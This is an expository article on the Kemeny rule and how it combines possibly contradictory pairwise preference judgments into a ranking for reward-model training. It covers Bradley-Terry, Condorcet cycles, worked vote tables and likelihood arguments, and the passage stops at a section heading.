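# The Kemeny rule for combining pairwise preferences into a ranking for reward models

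## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and preference cycles

The Kemeny rule is a method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, for combining many pairwise judgments into one ranking. Each judgment only places one option above another. The judgments may contradict one another, and the rule returns the ranking that agrees with the largest total weight of judgments. Language model developers collect many such judgments by having people or other models read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores or compares responses to provide the signal for training a language model.

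### From a choice to a data point

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, so it enters the dataset as "chosen" and the second as "rejected".

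Developers ask annotators to choose between answers because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one themselves, and because many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no correct answer to check against. The label is relative, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong, in which case "chosen" means only the less wrong of the two. Some interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers one response, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary label before training, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one get the same label.

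Annotators sometimes compare more than two responses at once. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, recount that the first work on language models had people choose among four completions, and that later projects moved to pairs. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six pairwise labels. Labels from one person's ranking cannot contradict each other. Contradictions can arise when a developer pools labels from several people, or when one judge compares the pairs separately without seeing the whole list.

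Human labels are expensive. Lambert's textbook puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and many teams use the judgments of an AI model instead. The textbook also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how often the annotators behind a given model contradicted one another.

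### Reward models in reinforcement learning

A reward model is usually a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Conversation has no built-in score as a game does, so the reward model supplies the reward.

Training then has two stages. The developer first fits the reward model to pooled comparisons from many annotators, and afterwards trains the language model (the "policy", π) to maximize

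E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before this stage. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward between two responses can shift a lot of probability from one to the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a mistake in combining the annotators' judgments may therefore look minor in the reward model but become large in the finished policy.

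GRPO, a widely used algorithm, explicitly compares responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of responses, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. A response becomes more probable if it scores above the group's average. Because GRPO requires a score for every response in the group, a method for ranking several responses to one prompt could be useful.

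### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons are not numbers, and most reward models bridge the gap with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each item i a strength p_i greater than zero, and suppose that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r_i, which can be any real number, turns this into

P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

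The logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

To train a reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping its sign gives a loss to minimize, which for a single comparison is

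loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Here r(preferred) is the model's score for the response the annotator chose, r(rejected) is its score for the other response to the same prompt, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset, in the hope that the model will also give sensible scores to responses no annotator has seen.

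Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting one score to everybody's choices assumes annotators are interchangeable, each giving a noisy reading of a common scale. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic questions, but much less so when annotators from different backgrounds want different things from an answer.

### Scores and verdicts

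A reward model trained in this way is *discriminative*. It is typically a language model with a linear function (a "head") in place of its output layer. The head turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number.

A *generative* reward model can still write text. It receives the prompt and both responses, often writes an analysis, and then says whether A or B is better. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model instructed to act as an impartial judge. Developers can also train one on human preferences. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as −log π(w = l | s), where s is the text containing the instructions, the prompt and the two responses, l is the annotator's label (A or B), and w is the label that the model predicts. This is the usual next-word training of a language model, applied to the word that names the winner. Surveys differ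 slightly on the boundary between generative and discriminative models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts both written critiques and token probabilities as generative output, while *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reserves "discriminative" for models that output only numbers, so a model that writes an explanation and then gives a score can still be generative. The relevant kind for the Kemeny rule compares two responses and returns a verdict.

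Sources differ on which type judges better. According to Lambert's lecture, generative models tend to score lower than trained reward models on the standard tests. Wang and colleagues trained one of each on the same labeled data, starting from the same small model (LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct), and found that the generative version was significantly better at picking the preferred response. The two claims may be compatible, because Lambert is describing a judge that a developer prompts instead of training, whereas Wang and colleagues trained both of their models on preferences.

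The more important difference here is consistency. A discriminative model gives each response a numerical score, so its preferences among three responses always form a consistent order, possibly with ties. A generative model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it may give different verdicts when given the same comparison twice.

### The table of votes

Suppose there are several judgments for each pair of responses to one prompt. The vote count w_ij is the number (or total weight) of judgments in favor of response i over response j. The margin of i over j is w_ij − w_ji, and a majority prefers i if the margin is positive.

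The same information defines a directed graph in which each response is a point and an arrow runs from i to j with weight w_ij. Keeping only the heavier arrow of each pair gives the majority graph, in which every arrow runs from the winner of a pair to its loser.

The votes can come from different people or from one judge asked many times. Wang and colleagues use a single judge, a generative reward model. The points in their graph are responses that the language model has just produced, and the weight of an arrow is the number of times the reward model returned that preference over repeated queries. Human preferences shaped the reward model in training, but no human annotator has compared the responses in the graph.

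Tables of human votes often lack data for some pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The items in this analysis are whole models, not responses to a single prompt. One part of it covers 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, but only 74 of the 496 possible pairs appear. Vote counts can also be lost before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair and treat the other votes as noise, which makes a vote of 2 to 1 indistinguishable from a vote of 3 to 0.

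### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majorities can contradict themselves even if no voter does. Three annotators and three responses are enough:

- Annotator 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Annotator 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Annotator 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

Each of them holds a perfectly consistent ranking. Counting their preferences pair by pair gives this table, in which each row shows how many annotators prefer that response to the one at the head of the column:

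| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | – |

Two annotators out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority graph has a cycle. Reversing annotator 3's preference between A and C would be enough to break it. Two out of three would then prefer A to C, and the majorities would give the ranking A, B, C.

No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. To match the majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which would make A's score greater than itself. This is true with or without the logistic formula and for a neural network of any size. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers. They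 prove that, when no pair ties, such a model exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Without ties or cycles, some response beats all the others, so we can construct the scores by giving that response the top score, setting it aside, and repeating with the rest.

They also show that checking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle implies one. Suppose a longer cycle has A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, the three form a cycle by themselves. If A beats C, removing B leaves a shorter cycle, and the same argument applies again.

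Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula exactly requires more than getting the order right. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers i to j equals r_i − r_j, so the log-odds around any loop must sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that no scalar reward fits the preferences if the sum around a loop is not zero. In Condorcet's example, each majority has odds of 2 to 1, so each log-odds is 0.69 and the sum is 2.08. The sum can also be nonzero when there is no majority cycle. If 60 percent prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C, the formula requires about 69 percent to prefer A to C. If the actual figure is 60 percent, the order A, B, C still agrees with every majority, but the formula cannot match all three percentages.

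Training still runs when the preferences form a cycle. For the three annotators' votes, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A, B and C have equal scores, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although two of the three annotators agreed on each pair.

How common cycles are depends heavily on assumptions about the annotators. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of annotators holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 percent of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that with three or more annotators who pick their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and they extend the result, within limits, to annotators who lean toward some responses. The theorem applies to long lists and gives no rate for the handful of responses that a developer might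 compare on one prompt. The frequency in real data has to be measured.

One way to handle preference cycles is to give up the single score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model against a preference model that can represent A over B over C over A. Liu and colleagues favor a method in which two policies compete to be preferred by a pairwise model. A developer who wants to keep a single ranking has to overrule some of the judgments. If the three majorities in a cycle were 9 to 1, 8 to 2 and 6 to 4, most people would discard the 6 to 4 majority. Condorcet's own example has no majority that is so clearly the weakest, and in a larger graph, where a single arrow can belong to many cycles, the choice is hard to make by eye. The developer needs a rule for choosing which ranking should represent contradictory judgments.

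## What the Kemeny rule computes

The Kemeny rule assigns a number to every possible ranking of the responses and chooses the ranking with the highest number. That number is the ranking's agreement, the total weight of the judgments it respects. With π standing for a ranking (and no longer for a language model's policy),

Agree(π) = the sum of w_ij over all pairs in which π places i above j.

The votes on the other side of each pair make up the disagreement:

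Disagree(π) = the sum of w_ji over the same pairs.

Every judgment about a pair either matches the order in π or contradicts it, so the two sums add up to the total weight of the judgments. A ranking with three more votes of agreement than another therefore has three fewer votes of disagreement. Wang and colleagues use this identity to prove that a ranking with the greatest agreement also has the least disagreement. Any such ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

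### A worked example

Suppose there are nine judgments on each pair of three responses. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, so every ranking must overrule at least one of them. Three responses have six possible rankings:

| Ranking | Agreement | Disagreement | Majorities overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 | 10 | C over A (5–4) |
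| C, A, B | 5 + 7 + 3 = 15 | 12 | B over C (6–3) |
| A, C, B | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 | 13 | B over C (6–3), C over A (5–4) |
| B, C, A | 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 | 14 | A over B (7–2) |
| B, A, C | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 | 15 | A over B (7–2), C over A (5–4) |
| C, B, A | 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 | 17 | A over B (7–2), B over C (6–3) |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. It respects 17 of the 27 judgments and overrules only the 5–4 majority.

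Each total in the disagreement column is the number of votes on the losing sides of the pairs plus the margins of the majorities that the ranking overrules, which Madarasi (2026) states as a lemma in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. The losing sides of the three pairs hold 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 votes, and even a ranking that followed every majority would contradict those 9. The ranking A, B, C overrules a majority with a margin of 1, so its total is 10, and C, A, B overrules one with a margin of 3, so its total is 12. A Kemeny ranking is therefore one that makes the sum of the overruled margins as small as possible.

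With three responses in a cycle, this always means overruling the narrowest majority. With four or more, it can be better to overrule several narrow majorities than one wide one. Suppose four annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D, three rank them B, C, D, A, and two rank them C, D, A, B. A then beats B by 6 to 3, while C and D each beat A by 5 to 4. B beats both C and D by 7 to 2, and everyone prefers C to D. Overruling the majority for A over B would break every cycle, but that majority has a margin of 3. Overruling the majorities for C and D over A also breaks every cycle, and their margins add up to only 2. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, with an agreement of 37 against 36 for B, C, D, A.

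A related method, Slater's rule, overrules as few majorities as possible, regardless of their size. In this example it chooses B, C, D, A. According to *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017), the two rules differ in that Kemeny's takes the size of each majority into account.

### Distance from the annotators' rankings

If each annotator has ranked all the responses, a Kemeny ranking can also be defined as a ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the annotators' rankings. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they place in opposite orders. For example, the distance between A, B, C and C, A, B is 2, because the rankings agree on the order of A and B but disagree on the other two pairs.

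The two descriptions are equivalent because an annotator who ranks all the responses casts one vote on each pair. The annotator's distance from π is the number of those votes that π contradicts, and adding the distances over all annotators gives Disagree(π). The votes in the three-response example could come from four annotators who rank A, B, C; three who rank C, A, B; and two who rank B, C, A. The distances of these rankings from A, B, C are 0, 2 and 2, so the total is 4 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, as in the table.

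The rule minimizes the total distance to the annotators' rankings, even if some annotators end up much further from the result than others. If five annotators rank A, B, C and four rank C, B, A, the five outvote the four on every pair, so the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, the exact reverse of what the four wanted. Madarasi also studies a different objective, which minimizes the distance to the annotator furthest from the result. A, C, B would be better under that objective because it is at distance 1 from the five and 2 from the four.

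The description by distance requires annotators who hold rankings, but a table of separate comparisons may not correspond to any set of rankings. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so nine rankings can give those preferences at most 18 votes in total. The three-response example reaches this limit, with 7 + 6 + 5 = 18. If A had beaten B by 8 to 1 and the other counts were unchanged, the total would be 19, and no nine rankings could have produced the table. A generative reward model that compares each pair separately could still produce it, and the sums for agreement and disagreement would be calculated in the same way.

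### From Condorcet to Kemeny

Kemeny (1959) introduced the rule in *Mathematics without Numbers* and justified the distance behind it, in a version that allows ties within a ranking. According to Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, he showed that it is the only distance that satisfies five conditions. One of these, neutrality, requires that renaming the options not change the distance. Can and Storcken prove that four of the five conditions are enough.

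The economist Peyton Young argues in *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994) that the idea is much older, and that Condorcet proposed a rudimentary form of it in 1785 to find the ranking most likely to be correct. In one of Condorcet's examples, sixty voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Young adds up the pairwise votes in favor of each ranking and calls the sum its "support", which is the same as agreement. The ranking b, c, a has the most support, with 104 votes out of 180, and a, b, c comes second with 100. The top ranking breaks the cycle by overriding the smallest majority, the one for a over b.

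Young thinks Condorcet became confused when he tried to extend the argument to more than three options. Young's own solution is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the greatest support however many options there are. The rule therefore has two justifications, as a compromise among rankings and as an estimate of a true ranking. The second justification depends on assumptions about how judges make mistakes.

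### Removing arrows from a graph

Computer scientists know the same problem as finding a minimum feedback arc set. This is a set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles.

If we list the responses in a column in the order of some ranking, some arrows point down and others point up. Removing all the upward arrows leaves no cycles, because a path that only moves down can't return to its start. Conversely, if removing some set of arrows leaves no cycles, we can list the responses so that every remaining arrow points down, and any upward arrow must then be among those removed. Finding the set of arrows with the least total weight whose removal leaves no cycles is therefore the same as finding the ranking whose upward arrows have the least total weight.

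If the graph has an arrow for every vote count, the upward arrows add up to the disagreement, which is 10 for the ranking A, B, C in the three-response example. In the majority graph, where each arrow is weighted by its margin, the total to remove is 1. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proves the equivalence for the majority graph, including when some pairs have no judgments.

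A program that mixes the two, keeping only the winner's arrow but weighting it by the winner's votes, may not find a Kemeny ranking. In the four-response example above, it would assign a penalty of 5 + 5 = 10 to overruling the two narrow majorities and a penalty of 6 to overruling A over B, so it would choose B, C, D, A.

### Consistency and correctness

Wang and colleagues state that their use of the rule can "recover a globally consistent ranking" from contradictory preferences. Their one-line proof of consistency is that a ranking is a total order, so if it places i above j and j above k, it also places i above k. This is true of every ranking, including alphabetical order and C, B, A, which has the lowest agreement in the example.

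Only the Kemeny rule guarantees the ranking that agrees most with the judgments, but the judgments may be wrong. If a generative reward model always prefers the longer answer, its votes will be unanimous on each pair and contain no cycles, and the Kemeny ranking will agree with all of them by ordering the answers by length. Whether the ranking with the most agreement is likely to be right depends on what kinds of mistakes the judges make and whether they make them independently.

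### Tied rankings

Several rankings can tie for the greatest agreement. In Condorcet's cycle of three annotators, where each majority is 2 to 1, the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B all have an agreement of 5. Each response comes first in one of them and last in another, so the rule doesn't determine which response is best.

A single changed vote can also create a tie. If one annotator in the nine-vote example switched from B to C, B's majority over C would shrink from 6–3 to 5–4. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B would then tie at 16, although C is last in one and first in the other.

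Ties are especially common when there are few annotators. Madarasi points out that with two input rankings, each pair they disagree on adds one disagreement whichever way the final ranking places it, so any ranking that respects the pairs they agree on is optimal. If two annotators rank eight responses in opposite orders, all 40,320 rankings tie. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) notes that for a family of rules that includes Kemeny's, many ties can make the number of optimal rankings grow exponentially. Muravyov (2013) treats multiple optimal rankings as a practical obstacle in measurement work, where laboratories want a single consensus.

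The rule is formally defined to return all the optimal rankings, but a program often returns only one. The choice may then depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the language model generated the responses. A developer could instead choose an optimal ranking at random, or average each response's position over all of them. In Condorcet's cycle every response has an average position of 2, which correctly treats them as tied. A developer could also use only the pairs that every optimal ranking places in the same order. For example, if one annotator ranks A, B, C, D and another ranks B, A, C, D, both of those rankings are optimal. The developer would then leave the order of A and B undecided but place C below both and above D.

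### Missing comparisons

If nobody has compared i with j, then w_ij and w_ji are both zero and the pair adds nothing to the agreement of any ranking. The rule still places both responses, using the other comparisons. For example, if judges prefer A to B by 7 to 2 and B to C by 6 to 3, and nobody has compared A with C, the ranking A, B, C has an agreement of 13 and no other ranking has more than 10. The rule therefore places A above C.

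At other times the remaining comparisons do not determine the order. If A beats both B and C but nobody has compared B with C, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B tie. A pair whose votes split 4 to 4 has the same effect on the choice as a pair without votes, because it adds the same amount to every ranking's score. The Kemeny ranking alone therefore does not show whether two neighboring responses are close in quality or lack data.

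The share of pairs with no comparison depends on how people give their judgments. Jiang and colleagues describe a Netflix dataset in which 99 percent of the possible film ratings are absent. Only 0.22 percent of the pairs of films have no comparison, because each viewer who rated several films implicitly compared all of them. Annotators who each judge a single pair cover the pairs much more slowly. In the Chatbot Arena votes, about 85 percent of the pairs would contribute nothing to the agreement.

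### Counts, margins and shares

Even if every pair has some votes, one may have hundreds and another only a few. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give a pair with many votes.

Raw counts and margins lead to the same choice of ranking. Adding up the margins w_ij − w_ji over all pairs with i ranked above j gives Agree(π) − Disagree(π). Since Agree(π) + Disagree(π) is the same for every ranking, this difference is greatest exactly when Agree(π) is greatest. This holds even if some pairs have more judgments than others. A judgment of "equally good" can count as half a vote for each side or be left out, because neither choice changes the margin.

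Vote shares can lead to a different ranking. Suppose the votes are as follows:

| Majority | Votes | Margin | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 12–8 | 4 | 60% |
| B over C | 3–1 | 2 | 75% |
| C over A | 8–2 | 6 | 80% |

These majorities form a cycle. The majority for B over C has the smallest margin, so using counts gives the ranking C, A, B, which agrees with 21 of the 34 votes. The majority for A over B has the smallest share, so using shares gives B, C, A instead. The shares that agree with this ranking add up to 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.95, compared with 1.65 for C, A, B.

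Both choices have a weakness. With counts, a vote of 520 to 480 outweighs a vote of 9 to 1, because the margins are 40 and 8. This may be undesirable if the first pair has more votes only because a website happened to show it more often. With shares, a single judgment counts as much as a vote of 100 to 0, because both are unanimous. Jiang and colleagues allow for both approaches by multiplying each pair's average preference, which lies between −1 and 1, by a weight. If the weight is the number of judgments, the product is the margin. They add that this choice of weights is not meant to be rigid and that a developer could use prior knowledge about which comparisons matter more.

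The problem disappears if every compared pair receives the same number of judgments, because each share is then the count divided by the same constant. This is easy to arrange with a generative reward model. In their main voting experiments, Wang and colleagues query the model eight times per comparison, though this allows a pair to tie at 4 to 4.

Weights can also reflect how reliable each judge is. Young gives the example of a central bank committee on which two members have been right 90 percent of the time and three have been right 60 percent of the time. The three less accurate members still provide useful information, but their votes should count for less. If the members judge independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which gives each of the two more accurate members about 5.4 times the vote of each other member. The same weights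 apply to the Kemeny rule with more than two options. Setting them requires a record of how often each judge has been right, which is hard to obtain for prompts that have no correct answer.

### When the rule has nothing to do

With two responses there are only two rankings. The ranking A, B has agreement w_AB and the ranking B, A has agreement w_BA, so the Kemeny rule is just a majority vote. If there is only one judgment, the rule returns that judgment. A dataset with two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle within a prompt, however much the annotators disagree.

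The Kemeny rule adds nothing to a single annotator's complete ranking, or to comparisons that a developer derives from a discriminative reward model's scores, because neither contains cycles. More generally, when no pair ties and the majorities form no cycle, the only Kemeny ranking is the one that agrees with every majority. Any other ranking would overrule at least one majority and add its margin to the disagreement.

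Large majorities can rule out cycles if each judge has ranked all the responses. Madarasi uses the classical result that the majority preferences are transitive if more than two thirds of the rankings support the majority on every pair. This holds because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three. For nine annotators, a majority of at least 7 to 2 on every pair is enough. The guarantee does not apply to a generative reward model that judges each pair separately, because it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by 9 to 0 each time.

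The Kemeny rule can change a result only when a prompt has at least three responses and the votes on them form a cycle. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models on 40,500 labeled examples, each a choice between two responses. They apply the rule only later, during reinforcement learning, to the eight responses the language model produces for each prompt.

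## When the Kemeny ranking recovers the true order

The argument for treating a Kemeny ranking as an estimate of the true order starts from three assumptions. First, the responses have one correct order from best to worst, and any judgment that contradicts it is a mistake. This assumption is more plausible for proofs than for poems. Second, every judgment is correct with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2. Third, mistakes are independent, so an error in one judgment doesn't change the probability of an error in another.

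### The most likely order

Suppose that the ranking π is the correct order. Each judgment that agrees with π is then right, which had probability p, and each judgment that disagrees with π is wrong, which had probability 1 − p. Since the mistakes are independent, these probabilities multiply. The probability of getting exactly this set of judgments, called the likelihood of π, is

p^Agree(π) × (1 − p)^Disagree(π).

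Agreement and disagreement add up to the total number of judgments, W, so the same quantity equals

(1 − p)^W × (p / (1 − p))^Agree(π).

The first factor is the same for every ranking. The second grows with agreement because p is greater than 1/2, which makes p / (1 − p) greater than 1. The ranking with the most agreement therefore has the highest likelihood. Braverman and Mossel (2007) make the same point in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* by writing the log-likelihood as a positive constant times the ranking's score, plus another constant.

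You don't need to know p to find this ranking, because it is the same for any p between 0.5 and 1. The value of p only affects how much more likely the ranking is than the others. In the nine-vote example, A, B, C agrees with 17 judgments and C, A, B agrees with 15, so A, B, C is 2.25 times as likely as C, A, B at p = 0.6 and 5.4 times as likely at p = 0.7.

The premises also imply that the correct weights are raw counts, not shares. Each judgment contributes one factor to the likelihood, so a pair with more judgments should have more influence.

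### The Mallows model

Annotators who submit complete rankings do not quite fit this calculation. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so one annotator's judgments on different pairs cannot all be independent. The standard model of noisy rankings, which Mallows published in 1957, gets around this by throwing cycles away. As Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, describe it, an annotator compares every pair, gets each comparison right with probability p, and starts again from the beginning if the results contain a cycle. If the correct order is π, the probability that the annotator ends up with the ranking σ is proportional to

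φ^d(σ, π), where φ = (1 − p) / p

and d is the Kendall tau distance. At p = 0.7 every additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less than half as likely. An annotator who ranks three responses then returns the correct order 43 percent of the time and its exact reverse 3 percent of the time.

For several independent annotators, the likelihood of π is proportional to φ raised to the total distance between π and their rankings. Because φ is less than 1, the likelihood is highest when the total distance is smallest, so the most likely order is again a Kemeny ranking.

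The restarts make annotators better at easy comparisons. With three responses and p = 0.7, they order neighbors in the true ranking correctly 70 percent of the time, but they place the best response above the worst 81 percent of the time. The effect is much stronger on long lists. Braverman and Mossel (2009) show in *Sorting from Noisy Information* that a single ranking from the Mallows model is already close to the truth, with no item far from its correct position. A table of independent comparisons does not provide such a starting point. A generative reward model that judges each pair separately is closer to the model of independent comparisons.

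*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives a training objective for language models from a Mallows-type model in which φ can vary with the prompt. That model uses a different distance between rankings than the Kemeny rule does, so its most likely order need not be a Kemeny ranking.

### The probability of the winning ranking

The most likely order may still be improbable. Suppose that all six orders of A, B and C were equally probable before anyone voted. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each order after the vote is its likelihood divided by the sum of all six likelihoods. For the nine-vote example this gives:

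| Ranking | Agreement | Probability if p = 0.6 | Probability if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| A, C, B | 14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| B, C, A | 13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

At p = 0.6, the Kemeny ranking A, B, C has probability 0.47. It is more than twice as probable as any other ranking but still more likely to be wrong than right. The top position is more certain. A is the best response with probability 0.61, because A also comes first in the ranking A, C, B. Tripling every vote count would raise the probability of A, B, C to 0.89.

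A developer who has an estimate of p can therefore report how likely the ranking is to be correct. The Kemeny rule returns only the ranking A, B, C, whether that probability is 0.47 or 0.89.

### The most likely best response

When a developer needs only the best response, the top of the most probable ranking may be the wrong choice. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, argued that even an option that beats every other by a majority is not always the most likely to be best, and that the Borda rule sometimes gives a better estimate. A response's Borda score is the total number of pairwise votes it receives against all the others.

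The four-response example, in which the Kemeny rule overruled two narrow majorities to reach A, B, C, D, shows that the most probable order may not begin with the response most likely to be best. If p = 0.6 and all 24 orders were equally probable beforehand, A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.33. The probability that a response is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that put it first, which is 0.39 for A and 0.47 for B. B's total is higher because three orders beginning with B agree with the comparisons almost as much as A, B, C, D does. A is more likely than B to be best only when p is above about 0.64.

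When p is close to 1/2 and every pair has the same number of votes, the response with the highest Borda score is the most likely to be best. All orders are then about equally likely, and an order's likelihood rises almost linearly with the number of votes it agrees with. A response's chance of being best therefore depends on the average agreement of the orders that put it first. The orders that put B first, for example, agree with every vote for B and, on average, with half of the votes between the other responses. The number of votes between the other responses is the same whichever response is first, so only the Borda score makes a difference. Here the Borda scores are 14 for A, 17 for B, 16 for C and 7 for D.

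Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, write that Young's analysis of the best option "appears to be flawed". He meant to assume a true ranking, but his calculation seems to allow the truth to contain cycles. His conclusion about Borda still holds, because Procaccia and others later proved it for true rankings. They also proved that when p is close to 1, the option most likely to be best comes first in some Kemeny ranking.

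Choosing between A and B therefore requires an estimate of p, though choosing a ranking does not. Elkind and Shah suggest returning every option that, for some value of p, is the most likely to be best. In this example, those options are A and B.

### Judges of unequal skill

The likelihood also explains the weights in Young's example of a central bank committee whose members are not equally accurate. If judge k is right with probability p_k, switching from disagreement to agreement with one of that judge's votes multiplies the likelihood by p_k / (1 − p_k), or adds

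log(p_k / (1 − p_k))

to its logarithm. The most likely order is the one with the greatest agreement when each vote has this weight. The weight is 0.41 for a judge who is right 60 percent of the time, 0.85 at 70 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. It is zero for a judge who guesses, and negative for one who is usually wrong, whose votes are evidence for the opposite order.

These weights can change the result. Suppose that the votes in the nine-vote example come from nine annotators with complete rankings, and that the three who rank C, A, B are right 80 percent of the time and the other six 60 percent. Each of the three should then have 3.4 times the weight of each of the other six. With these weights, C beats B by 10.3 to 6 and A by 12.3 to 4, while A beats B by 14.3 to 2. There is no longer a cycle, and the most likely order is C, A, B instead of A, B, C.

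Braverman and Mossel give a more general version, in which the weight of any signal about a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two possible orders. Developers could use this to weight the ratings of preference strength that they commonly discard. If "much better" is right 90 percent of the time and "slightly better" 60 percent, the two labels should have the same weights as judges with those accuracies.

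An annotator's accuracy may also change during the day, in which case a single p_k for each person is only an average. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists fatigue, mood and the examples an annotator has just seen among the influences on a label, and suggests weighting labels by their estimated quality.

### Close pairs and clear ones

A more basic problem is that some pairs are harder to judge than others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judgment is right with probability 0.95 if the two scores differ by 3, but only 0.55 if they differ by 0.2. A vote against the assumed order is therefore strong evidence that the order is wrong for the first pair, but very weak evidence for the second. The Kemeny rule gives both votes equal weight, so its ranking is no longer the maximum-likelihood estimate.

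The mismatch is worse when some pairs have many more votes than others. Suppose a pair with 1,000 votes splits 520 to 480. If every judgment is right with probability 0.7, the margin of 40 makes it practically certain that the majority is correct. But judges who are right 70 percent of the time would produce a split of about 700 to 300. The near tie suggests that this pair is harder than the others, so the constant-p formula overstates how strongly its votes support the majority's choice.

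The Kemeny ranking can still be correct when it is not the maximum likelihood estimate. If the better response in every pair has more than an even chance of winning each judgment, then with enough independent judgments on each pair, every majority will almost certainly be right. In that case there are no cycles, and the only Kemeny ranking is the true one. Bradley-Terry meets this condition whenever no two scores are equal. The number of judgments needed depends on the pairs with the closest scores. For the majority on a pair to be right with 95 percent probability, 11 judgments are enough if the score gap is 1, but a gap of 0.2 takes about 270.

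*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies algorithms that choose which pair to compare next. It proves that assuming Bradley-Terry, even when the model is correct, can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as the pairwise probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Bradley-Terry and its variants also often fit real comparisons badly, according to *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

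### Errors that judges share

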